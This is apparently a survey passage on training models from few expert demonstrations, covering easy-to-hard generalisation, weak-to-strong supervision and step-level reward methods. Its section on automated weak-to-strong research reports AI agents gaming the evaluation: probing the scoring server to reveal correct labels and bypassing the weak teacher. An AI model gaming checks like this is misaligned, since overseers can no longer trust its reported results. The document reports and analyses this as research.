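A thousand solutions were nearly enough for the medium problems, and more made little difference. This partly follows from how the tiers were defined, because Sun and colleagues called a problem medium if models with small-scale fine-tuning, such as s1.1 and LIMO, solved it more than half the time. But their own student models had trained on different examples and did just as well. The pattern also appeared on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out, so the model can't have memorised those problems in pretraining.

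Accuracy on the hard problems rose slowly as the training set grew, by roughly 12 points for each tenfold increase between 1,000 and 1 million examples. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to unreliability over many steps. They split one geometry problem into four parts, which s1.1 solved in 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of attempts. If the parts are independent, the chance of getting all four right is the product of these rates, about 33%, and s1.1 solved the whole problem in 37.5% of attempts. The chance of success would be far lower for a task with hundreds of such steps.

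Fine-tuned models solved almost none of the extremely hard problems. The 0.8% score is one success in 128 attempts, which could be a lucky guess. Even a student trained on a million of DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored zero, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored only 9.4%. STILL-3, a model that could run Python programs while it reasoned, scored 25%.

The two groups disagree about how much careful selection matters. Muennighoff and colleagues found that simpler ways of picking 1,000 examples, including random selection, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average. Sun and colleagues chose solutions to problems that closely resembled the test questions, and gained only about 5 points on the hard tier over a random set. Doubling the size of the random set raised the score more than this selection did. Sun and colleagues' pool contained only DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions, so a random sample may already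 have been good.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Training elicits an ability if the model could already use it occasionally and now does so more often, and teaches one if the model could not have succeeded before, however many times it tried. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as a sign that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) is more sceptical, and argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier findings about chat style suggested.

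The examples seem to have taught the students to work at length and check their work, which let them use mathematics they had already learned in pretraining. If the examples had taught mathematics itself, a student trained on algebra should have done best at algebra. Sun and colleagues trained separate students on 1,000 solutions from a single area, such as calculus, number theory or geometry, and all of them solved between 87% and 93% of attempts at the medium problems, which came from several areas. Shortening the solutions or using Gemini's traces lowered the score. Training on s1's traces also worked, although nearly half of them were wrong.

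The habit helped much less where the model probably lacked the knowledge. On exact-answer mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which requires specialised graduate-level knowledge, the starting model scored 5.6%, LIMO's fine-tuned model scored 7.6%, and s1.1 scored 5.2%.

A more direct test is to let the original model try each problem many times. In eight attempts each, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved a third of the AIME problems at least once. After training on 1,000 geometry solutions, it solved 90% at least once in 32 attempts, as many as DeepSeek-R1 did in eight. The training could have taught the model to solve the additional problems, but the original model's eight attempts are too few to tell. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing all eight attempts and an 8% chance of failing 256. A proper test would need thousands of attempts. Someone would also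 have to read the reasoning, because a model guessing at random has about a 63% chance of hitting a three-digit answer at least once in 1,000 tries.

Even then, a model may know every step of a solution but never choose the right first step. One of the extremely hard problems asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners all land where red ones had been. DeepSeek-R1 kept trying to count by angle of rotation and ran into calculations it couldn't finish. General advice to find a simpler method didn't help. When Sun and colleagues told it to divide the cases by the arrangement of the blue corners, it chose a workable approach. When they asked separately about the case with four blue corners, it correctly counted the 22 arrangements.

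## Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

Muennighoff et al. and Ye et al. both discarded the easy problems before fine-tuning on about a thousand solutions. A developer whose experts can solve only easy problems must instead train the student on those and hope that it also gets better at hard ones. Researchers call this improvement easy-to-hard generalisation. If it works well, a shortage of hard demonstrations matters much less. For example, a high-school teacher could supply the examples for training a model to do college physics.

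The elicitation hypothesis is a reason to expect training on easy tasks to improve performance on hard ones, since easy examples may be as good as hard ones at bringing out what the student learned in pretraining.

### How much of the gain easy examples recover

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four collections of questions. ARC has multiple-choice science questions for American pupils in third to eighth grade, roughly ages 8 to 14. MMLU is a larger multiple-choice test, and the paper used its science and mathematics questions at high-school and college level. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems at school level.

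Questions can be hard in many ways, so the researchers used seven measures of difficulty. Six reflect human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly smaller models do on a question after training on similar ones. The hardest questions often differed from one measure to another, but the student was less accurate on harder questions by every measure. For each measure, the researchers trained the student on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. In GSM8K, for example, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven.

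The main student was Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights. In some runs, "training" meant only putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, the researchers used 160 examples to fine-tune a small set of added weights or to fit a simple classifier to the model's internal values. They then calculated the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones had provided:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

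Each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or no examples. Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones. Training on easy examples has then recovered 8 of the 10 points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

The result was usually between 70% and 100%. When the examples were in the prompt, easy and hard ones worked equally well on ARC and MMLU. Fine-tuning on GSM8K gave a weaker result. This is a reason for caution, because GSM8K is the closest of the four benchmarks to learning from demonstrations: it is the only one in which the student must produce an answer instead of choosing one.

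Easy examples may also be better value. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, and found that spending the same money on easy examples more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy examples also gave better results if experts mislabelled 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones. Error rates that high are plausible, since even people with doctorates get up to 40% of questions wrong in some specialised areas of physics.

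The benefit shrank as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Third-grade questions don't teach college material, so the examples must have brought out knowledge that the model already had. They also did more than show the model the format of an answer, because performance still varied with the difficulty of the examples when the format stayed the same.

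A high percentage means that training on easy examples worked about as well as training on 10 or 160 hard ones, though the student may still have done poorly on the hard questions. Training on several thousand hard examples might have produced a much larger gap between the two. The researchers also needed correct answers to score the tests, so they could not include problems that nobody can solve. They could not rule out that Llama 2 had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

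### Training an evaluator on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, proposed using easy problems to train an evaluator instead of relying on the student alone. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and trained on the solutions to those problems. For levels 4 and 5 they used only the questions, as if nobody had solved them.

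An evaluator may transfer to hard problems better than a student because it has less to do. To solve a hard problem, a student has to find an approach and get every step right, while an evaluator can check the steps of a finished attempt one at a time. Many of those steps, such as rearranging an equation, also occur in easy problems. The evaluator can make mistakes and still be useful, as long as it tends to score correct attempts higher than wrong ones.

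The training solutions came from language models, because the human solutions in MATH skip many steps and are hard for a model to imitate. In one of the two data sets, GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people marked each step as right or wrong. In the other, ChatGPT wrote the solutions and software estimated whether each step was right.

Copying solutions to easy tasks already worked fairly well. A student model with 34 billion weights scored 32.2% on a test set covering all five levels, compared with 35.4% for one that had also trained on solutions to hard tasks. With the GPT-4 solutions, the gap was less than one percentage point.

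The evaluator helped further when it chose among many attempts. It estimates the chance that each step is right and multiplies these chances to score the solution. The software then adds up the scores of the solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose six of ten attempts give the answer 12 with a score of 0.2 each, and the other four give 15 with 0.6 each. A simple majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, because 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 is more than 6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

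Weighted voting had a larger advantage over a simple majority on harder problems. The larger student reached 52.5% with weighted voting over 1,024 attempts at each problem. No student exceeded 46.4% with a simple majority over 256 attempts, even after training on solutions at every level. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

Sun, Yu and colleagues also used the evaluator as the grader in reinforcement learning, so that a student with 7 billion weights could train on hard questions without known answers. The table shows the percentage of problems the student solved with one attempt at each.

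| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4's easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| Copying ChatGPT's easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The final 34.0% was slightly above the previous best for this kind of training, 33.0%, which came from a model trained on all levels. But most of the gain was on easy problems. The test set has about 260 hard problems, so the rise on these from 14.9% to 16.0% means the model solved about three more. Another reinforcement learning method, which used only the easy questions, reached exactly the same scores, so there is little evidence that practising on hard questions with this evaluator helped.

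The results on programming were similar. After training only on introductory problems, a student with 34 billion weights passed all the tests on 6% of interview-level problems. The share rose to 10.7% when an evaluator trained on the same easy problems chose the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, it rose from 1% to 3%, or two more problems out of 100.

The evaluator was therefore better at picking out correct solutions than at teaching the student to write them. It also can't pick a correct solution if none of the attempts is correct, which is likely on problems far above the student's level.

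### Where the transfer runs out

Chess puzzles give a finer scale of difficulty. The website Lichess counts each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the puzzle and the player, so puzzles get ratings on the same Elo scale as people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all ratings. Most training runs used 50,000 puzzles.

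On average, the students did better than the same models without fine-tuning, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 and above, the students did no better than the models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty here because they describe a whole sequence of moves, and the models predicted only the first.

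Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found the same pattern with newer models and six collections of questions. They measured difficulty by what models get wrong, using published results from more than 4,000 models on each collection. Their formula comes from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty, and the researchers chose the values that best fit the results. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 points higher.

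They sorted each collection into ten groups by difficulty. For each of seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they fine-tuned a separate copy on each group and tested it on the other nine. The copies improved most on groups next to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, copies trained on the easiest group did well on other easy questions but much worse on those of medium or higher difficulty. When the training and test groups were further apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the original model. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

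Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies, including those by Hase and by Sun and Yu, overestimated the transfer because they used human measures of difficulty and sorted tasks into only two or three broad levels. Many of the correlations between human measures and difficulty for models were near zero, and the strongest, for answer length in MATH, was 0.56. A set of questions that people find hard may therefore contain many that are easy for a model, so a student that does well on it hasn't necessarily generalized to much harder questions than it was trained on.

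Developers run short of demonstrations because people find the questions hard. If the model finds some of these questions easy, it doesn't need hard examples to learn them. For questions that both people and the model find hard, Kordi and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that training on easy examples will be enough.

Kordi and colleagues' experiment also has limits. All seven models had already learned to follow instructions, so fine-tuning may have had less left to bring out than in Llama 2. On ARC, training on one group of questions hardly ever helped with another. They also left out the scores of students tested at the difficulty they had trained on, so their charts don't show what share of the possible gain came from training on easy questions.

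*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) supports the same conclusion for distillation in which a student learns from a stronger model's responses to its own attempts. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on very hard ones, still learned, but generally did worse than students trained on a mixture. The mixture also covered more kinds of problem, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap.

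### A strong student with a weak teacher

So far the teacher has given correct answers, but only to easy questions. An overseer could also label the hard ones as well as they can and accept that many labels will be wrong. The main experiment of Burns and colleagues imitates this situation by replacing the person with a small model. Training then has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to make the weak teacher, and have it label new examples.
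2. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the copy trained on correct answers is right 90% of the time, which sets the ceiling. If the student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75% of the time, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. If the student only matched its teacher, the PGR would be 0.

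A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. In practice, students nearly always did better than their teachers. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on 22 standard language tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR ranged from almost 0 with the weakest teachers to more than 0.4 when the two models were close in size. For predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, it was only about 0.1. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to grade chatbots when training them on human feedback.

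The likely explanation is that a pretrained model has already learned something about the task and can predict correct answers more easily than another model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. With longer training, however, students began to learn the mistakes too. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but choosing that moment requires correct answers.

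Burns and colleagues got much better results by also training the student to trust itself. In place of the teacher's label, the student learns to predict a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

If the teacher gives "yes" a 30% chance, the student leans towards "yes" (counted as 1) and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student can then keep an answer that its teacher rates as probably wrong. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the two models were close in size, it helped little or made results worse.

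Hase and colleagues object to using the teacher's score as the starting point, because a strong model may beat a weak teacher without training. In the example above, if the student was already right 75% of the time before it saw a label, the PGR would still be 0.5, even though the labels taught it nothing. The objection applies most to the largest models. Burns and colleagues found that these models did far better than smaller ones on seven of the language tasks when simply asked the question.

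The analogy with human overseers is also imperfect. A future model that has read a great deal of human writing may copy human mistakes more easily than it would copy a small model's. The strong models in these experiments had also read human work on the same kinds of task in pretraining. Pretraining data would contain no examples of ability beyond any human's, so that ability may be harder to bring out.

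If the student already knows the answers, a developer might not need a teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a method using no outside labels matched or outperformed training on human labels. The tasks included training a general-purpose assistant.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests of such methods are too easy. In most of them, the most salient feature of a statement to the model is whether it is true, the training set has equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question has a definite answer. The self-trust method of Burns and colleagues relies on the second property, since it assumes in advance how many answers should be "yes". Real data often lack these properties, so Canavan and colleagues built data sets without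 them and tried both easy-to-hard training and methods without labels. No method worked reliably on any of the data sets, and combining the two approaches helped only partly.

### Claude agents on the same problem

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate research on weak teachers. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was one with 4 billion. The student had to judge which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and achieved a PGR of 0.23 at best.

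They then gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own model. Each agent could write code, train models and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

One of the methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and combines the teacher's label with the student's prediction. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher's label is B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. The student trains on these revised labels, and the procedure repeats with its new predictions.

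The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit as many times as they liked, so they could choose methods that happened to suit the test questions. Some also cheated. They changed the answer to a single question and saw whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct label. In a task about judging programs, agents ran the programs instead of using the teacher. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, and that people still need to inspect the results and the methods.

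Results on other tasks are a better test of the methods. The best method reached 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging programs, still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging programs. The programming results are the most relevant to easy-to-hard generalisation, because the training problems were easy to medium and some of the test problems were harder.

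The researchers also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they drew out the model's own opinions poorly, and they tried only one simple way of asking for them. The strong results so far come from one pair of small models. In every task, the student judged work rather than producing it, so the study produced possible ways to train evaluators, not new demonstrations.

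### Notes that let a person label the hard cases

None of these methods specifies how the student should generalize from the training examples to harder cases, so it may generalize wrongly. In particular, a student trained on human answers to easy questions may learn to give the answer a person would give, even on questions where it could give a more accurate one.

Paul Christiano proposed a way to let people decide instead. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version with an example about dog breeds. Suppose the overseers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have one set of photographs with correct breed labels and another without labels. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled set are on grass. A model trained on the labelled set may learn that a lot of white at the bottom of the picture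 means "husky", and then mislabel the huskies on grass.

Imitative generalisation searches for written notes that help a person label the photographs. It gives each set of notes z a score:

score(z) = log P(z) + sum of log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes, and P(y | x, z) is the chance that a person using them would give photograph x its correct label y. The sum covers all the labelled photographs. The procedure has four steps:

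1. Train models to predict both of these human judgments, since people can't read every set of notes that the search produces.
2. Search for the notes with the highest score, and keep collecting human judgments as the search reaches new kinds of notes.
3. Give the best notes to people, who use them to label a sample of the new photographs.
4. Train the student on those labels, so that it can label the rest.

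Suppose one set of notes describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and another says to look for snow. Both give a person a 90% chance of labelling each of 100 husky photographs correctly, so both get 100 × log 0.9, or about −10.5, for the second part of the score. If people assign the first set a prior probability of one in a thousand and the second one in a million, the totals are −17.4 and −24.4. The first set scores higher, and people using it can recognise a husky on grass.

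The student in the last step trains on photographs like those it will be used on, so it doesn't have to generalize from one kind of case to another. People do that generalizing when they judge which notes make sense. The demonstrations still come from people, but the notes let them demonstrate a task they couldn't do before.

The hardest part is finding good notes. A computer can't improve text with the small numerical adjustments that work for a model's weights, so the search may be very slow. The notes may also be too long for a person to use without AI help, perhaps from iterated amplification. And some knowledge may be impossible to express in words. People recognise a dog much better than they can describe one, and it's unclear what notes would help a person predict how a protein folds.

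The notes could instead be a neural network, with labels that describe what each part detects. A person could then use the part for "pointy ears" without knowing how it works. But the search might attach the label "husky" to a part that detects snow, which would fit the labelled photographs just as well. Somebody would have to notice that this part responds to snow and ignores ears, tails and fur.

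The post reports no experiments and calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Its most encouraging evidence is an anecdote about the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what each part of several image models responds to. The team that made it learned a lot from the pictures about telling dog breeds apart.

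## Getting more from each expert solution

Sometimes an expert can solve the hard problems but has time for only a few, while the student can solve almost none. The student then has to learn as much as possible from each solution. Several groups published methods for this in 2025 and 2026, after finding that small models often gained little or nothing from either standard training method, reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning.

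### Why both standard methods fail

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the student gets each step right 70% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. All the attempts in a group of 16 will fail 98.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has no better attempt to favour, because an attempt that went wrong at the last step counts the same as one that went wrong at the first. Developers often discard such groups to save computation, so the hardest problems have no effect on training.

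Fine-tuning can use the expert's solution even if the student never solves the problem itself, but it trains the student to reproduce that solution word for word. A small student may memorise long solutions without learning to reason that way. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the s1.1 set, which contains DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a thousand hard questions. The same set had greatly improved the 32-billion-weight version of this model on the AIME, but the 7-billion-weight version's average on four mathematics tests fell from 24.6% to 16.6%.

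*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) reports the same thing in a student fine-tuned on solutions by Gemini 3 Flash. After fine-tuning, the student solved 61% of training problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 29%, but its single-attempt success rate on the 2025 AIME fell from 51% to 10%.

### Scoring each step against the expert's

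Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), the method that Deng and her co-authors propose, makes a separate exercise of each step in the expert's solution. The student sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. A program compares that step with the expert's:

reward = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two steps, and M is the length of the passages they share. If the expert's step has 80 characters, the student's has 60 and they share 35, the reward is (2 × 35) / 140 = 0.5. A badly formatted response gets −1. The program doesn't score the student's reasoning, so the student can reach the expert's step in its own way. Since the rewards for different attempts usually vary, the student can learn from a problem it never solves.

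The table shows how different kinds of training on the s1.1 questions affected the student with 7 billion weights. R³ is an earlier method in which the student first finishes a nearly complete expert solution, then starts from earlier and earlier points in it.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces | 16.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 24.5 |
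| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's final solutions, then reinforcement learning | 17.4 |
| R³ | 26.6 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then reinforcement learning with a checker | 28.3 |

SRL avoided the damage that fine-tuning did, but it improved the original model only slightly. The improvement may be even smaller than reported, because the seven SRL scores that Deng and colleagues list average 26.9, not the 27.6 in their table. When they averaged 32 attempts at each problem, SRL raised the 2024 AIME score from 10.5% to 13.2% but lowered the 2025 score from 7.5% to 7.1%. The student remained far below DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the solutions and scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME.

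Splitting the solution into steps seems to help. When the program compared the student's whole solution with the expert's, the average was 25.9%. The choice of practice exercises also matters. SRL skips exercises where all the attempts earn nearly the same reward. Without this filter, the average was 24.7%, almost the same as with no training.

The method suits work that already consists of separate actions, such as the commands a programmer types. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 successful programming runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises and trained a coding model with 7 billion weights on them. This raised the share of real software issues the model could fix from 3.2% to 8.6%, or from 5.8% to 14.8% when it was told which files to change. SWE-Gym-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same starting model, fixed 4.2% and 8.4% in the same two settings. But SWE-Gym-7B came out before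 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it must have learned from different demonstrations, which may explain some of the gap.

Comparing text is a crude way to judge a step. If the expert writes "x = 12", a student that writes "x = 13" gets 0.83, while one that writes "12 = x" gets only 0.5. The student also always continues from the expert's earlier steps during training, as in behaviour cloning, so it doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes. The expert's solution must also divide cleanly into steps. The numbered headings in DeepSeek-R1's solutions made this easy, and Deng and colleagues left out any solutions without them.

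### Credit for getting part of the way

Progressive point matching, which Fu and his co-authors proposed in September 2026, lets the student take a different route from the expert's. It starts from one reference solution per problem, which a person or a model can write. A language model picks out the solution's "reasoning points", which are intermediate results that later steps rely on, such as a lemma in a proof. The student then attempts the problem alone. The software cuts the attempt into segments, usually four, and a judge (a Gemini model in the mathematics experiments) counts how many points the student has reached by the end of each:

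reward for a segment = points reached by its end − points reached before it

Suppose the solution has ten points and the student has reached 2, 5, 5 and 5 of them by the end of the four segments. The segments earn rewards of 2, 3, 0 and 0, so training reinforces only the first half of the attempt. Reaching a point also earns credit for all the points that lead up to it. A student that finds the final answer in a different way therefore gets all ten, and can't do better by following the expert more closely. A student too weak to reach the answer may still do best by collecting easy points.

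Partial credit matters more as problems get longer. If each step succeeds with probability p and a problem has n steps, Fu and colleagues prove that the ratio of signal to random noise in ordinary reinforcement learning shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). At p = 0.7, going from 10 steps to 20 cuts the ratio to about a sixth. With segment rewards, under some conditions, the ratio shrinks no faster than 1 / log n.

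The experiment used GSM-Infinite, which generates arithmetic problems of any chosen length. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and each method had the same amount of training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Verifree (rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more likely) | 82.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
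| Point matching, one reward per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Point matching, one reward per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On short problems, segment rewards did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. On the longest ones, they more than doubled its score.

The results on competition mathematics were less clear. After point matching, the student solved 25.8% of its training problems with one attempt, compared with 20.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also scored higher on the HMMT 2025 contest (37.9% to 35.4%), but lower on the 2025 AIME (53.5% to 56.0%).

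Instead of giving partial credit, a developer can give hints that make success more likely. Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), as Fu and colleagues describe it, puts the beginning of a reference solution in the prompt and tells the student to continue without repeating it. In the 20-step example, a student that sees the first 12 steps has 8 left to do, so its chance of success rises from 0.08% to 5.8%. That is above the 2 or 3% that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted before training on a task. The student never has to copy the expert's text, but it may learn habits that work only when part of the solution is in the prompt.

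Fu and colleagues compared POPE and point matching on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts, using solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. POPE did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and every other earlier method they tried, and point matching did better than POPE.

Students trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt also did better than those trained with 8,000 when both could use 16,000 in the test. The researchers think the longer limit was just long enough for the student to succeed occasionally, which taught it to rush and guess. With the shorter limit, it never succeeded, so it could earn rewards only by making progress.

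Point matching depends on the judge. To choose the judge's instructions, Fu and colleagues gave the student increasingly long parts of the reference solution and checked whether the judge's counts rose with the student's actual success rate. The instructions they chose gave a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary grading prompt. A developer working on a hard task in a new field would need to repeat this check, which requires answers that somebody can mark right or wrong.

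### A critic that learns from finished answers

Experts often leave only a finished piece of work, such as a poem or an analyst's report, with no record of how they produced it. No program can check most such work. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a critic to provide the reward instead. Their method, RARO, shows the critic a question with two answers, one by the expert and one by the student. The critic reasons about them and then picks the expert's or declares a tie. In the two mathematical tasks, the rewards were as follows:

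- The student gets 1 if the critic takes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
- The critic gets 1 if it picks the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

A critic that is less than 55% sure does better by declaring a tie. The same model plays both roles, and reinforcement learning improves it at both.

This is close to the scheme that Christiano criticised with his example of a player who can't learn to collect stars. If the critic can always pick out the expert's answers, all the student's attempts score 0 and it learns nothing. Training can also cycle, with the student returning to old tricks that the critic no longer detects. Cai and colleagues prevent this by mixing the student's earlier answers into the critic's training. Without this mixing, a student's accuracy on one of the tasks fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

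The researchers used three tasks, which were Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In Countdown, the student must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, given 19, 11, 48 and 6, one solution is 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The demonstrations were GPT-5's solutions. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems, and the researchers used its answers without the reasoning. For poetry, the experts were human poets, whose work came from about 40,000 poems on the Poetry Foundation's website. GPT-5 wrote a short request to go with each poem and judged whether the student's poem was better than the human one.

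The table gives the percentage of problems solved or comparisons won. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights.

| Task and student size | Original model | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
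| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | none available |

On Countdown, RARO did almost as well as training with a real checker. The student learned to try one combination after another and reject those that missed the target, although GPT-5's answers didn't show it how. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when it could write twice as much as in training, while the fine-tuned student did no better with the extra length. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, RARO did clearly worse than training with a real checker.

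The critic is also useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 attempts in a knockout tournament raised the larger student's accuracy on DeepMath from about 58% to 68%.

RARO works without a checker, but it still needs many demonstrations. The Countdown dataset had about 131,000 puzzles and DeepMath had about 103,000 problems. RARO also needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker. No student outperformed the source of its demonstrations. The Countdown dataset contained only puzzles that GPT-5 had solved, and the poetry student won about a quarter of its comparisons, while a poet of equal skill would win about half. The poetry result also depends on GPT-5's judgments, and the student's scores fluctuated during training.

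### Inferring a reward for each step

RARO's critic judges only the answer, but a critic given an expert's full reasoning traces can also learn to judge the steps. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) call their version R-AIRL in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an expert is trying to achieve from their behaviour, and using that as the reward.

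A critic that only had to separate expert traces from student traces might learn to recognise the expert's style. R-AIRL therefore sorts traces mainly by their answers. The good examples are the expert's traces and those of the student's that reach the expert's answer. The bad ones are the student's other traces and copies of the expert's with errors deliberately added. The critic learns to give each token a probability D that it belongs to a good trace, and the reward is

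reward = log D − log(1 − D)

This is about 2.2 if D is 90%, 0 if D is 50% and −2.2 if D is 10%. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

R-AIRL uses the expert's answer as its checker, so it needs no separate one. If the expert is wrong and the student is right, R-AIRL counts the student's trace as a bad example.

The students had between 4 and 8 billion weights. People wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, and language models wrote those for MMLU-Pro. For MedReason, a set of medical questions, models wrote the demonstrations and doctors checked their quality. R-AIRL did better than fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of student and task. On GSM8K the gains were large, such as from 70.1% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the other two tasks the gains were at most 2.5 points, with margins of error of about 2 points, and one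 student did worse with R-AIRL on both.

R-AIRL was mainly compared with fine-tuned students rather than the original models. Since fine-tuning can make a small model worse, some of R-AIRL's advantage may come from avoiding that damage. The tasks are also easier than those on which ordinary reinforcement learning fails, so the results don't show whether R-AIRL would help a student that always fails.

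Scoring only the last token usually gave the best student. Scoring every token gave more detailed feedback, but the critic's mistakes disrupted training, and Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K. These detailed scores were more useful for finding errors. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, changed one number or operation, and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's score. That drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. Natural mistakes may be harder to find, because the critic had seen deliberately damaged solutions in training.

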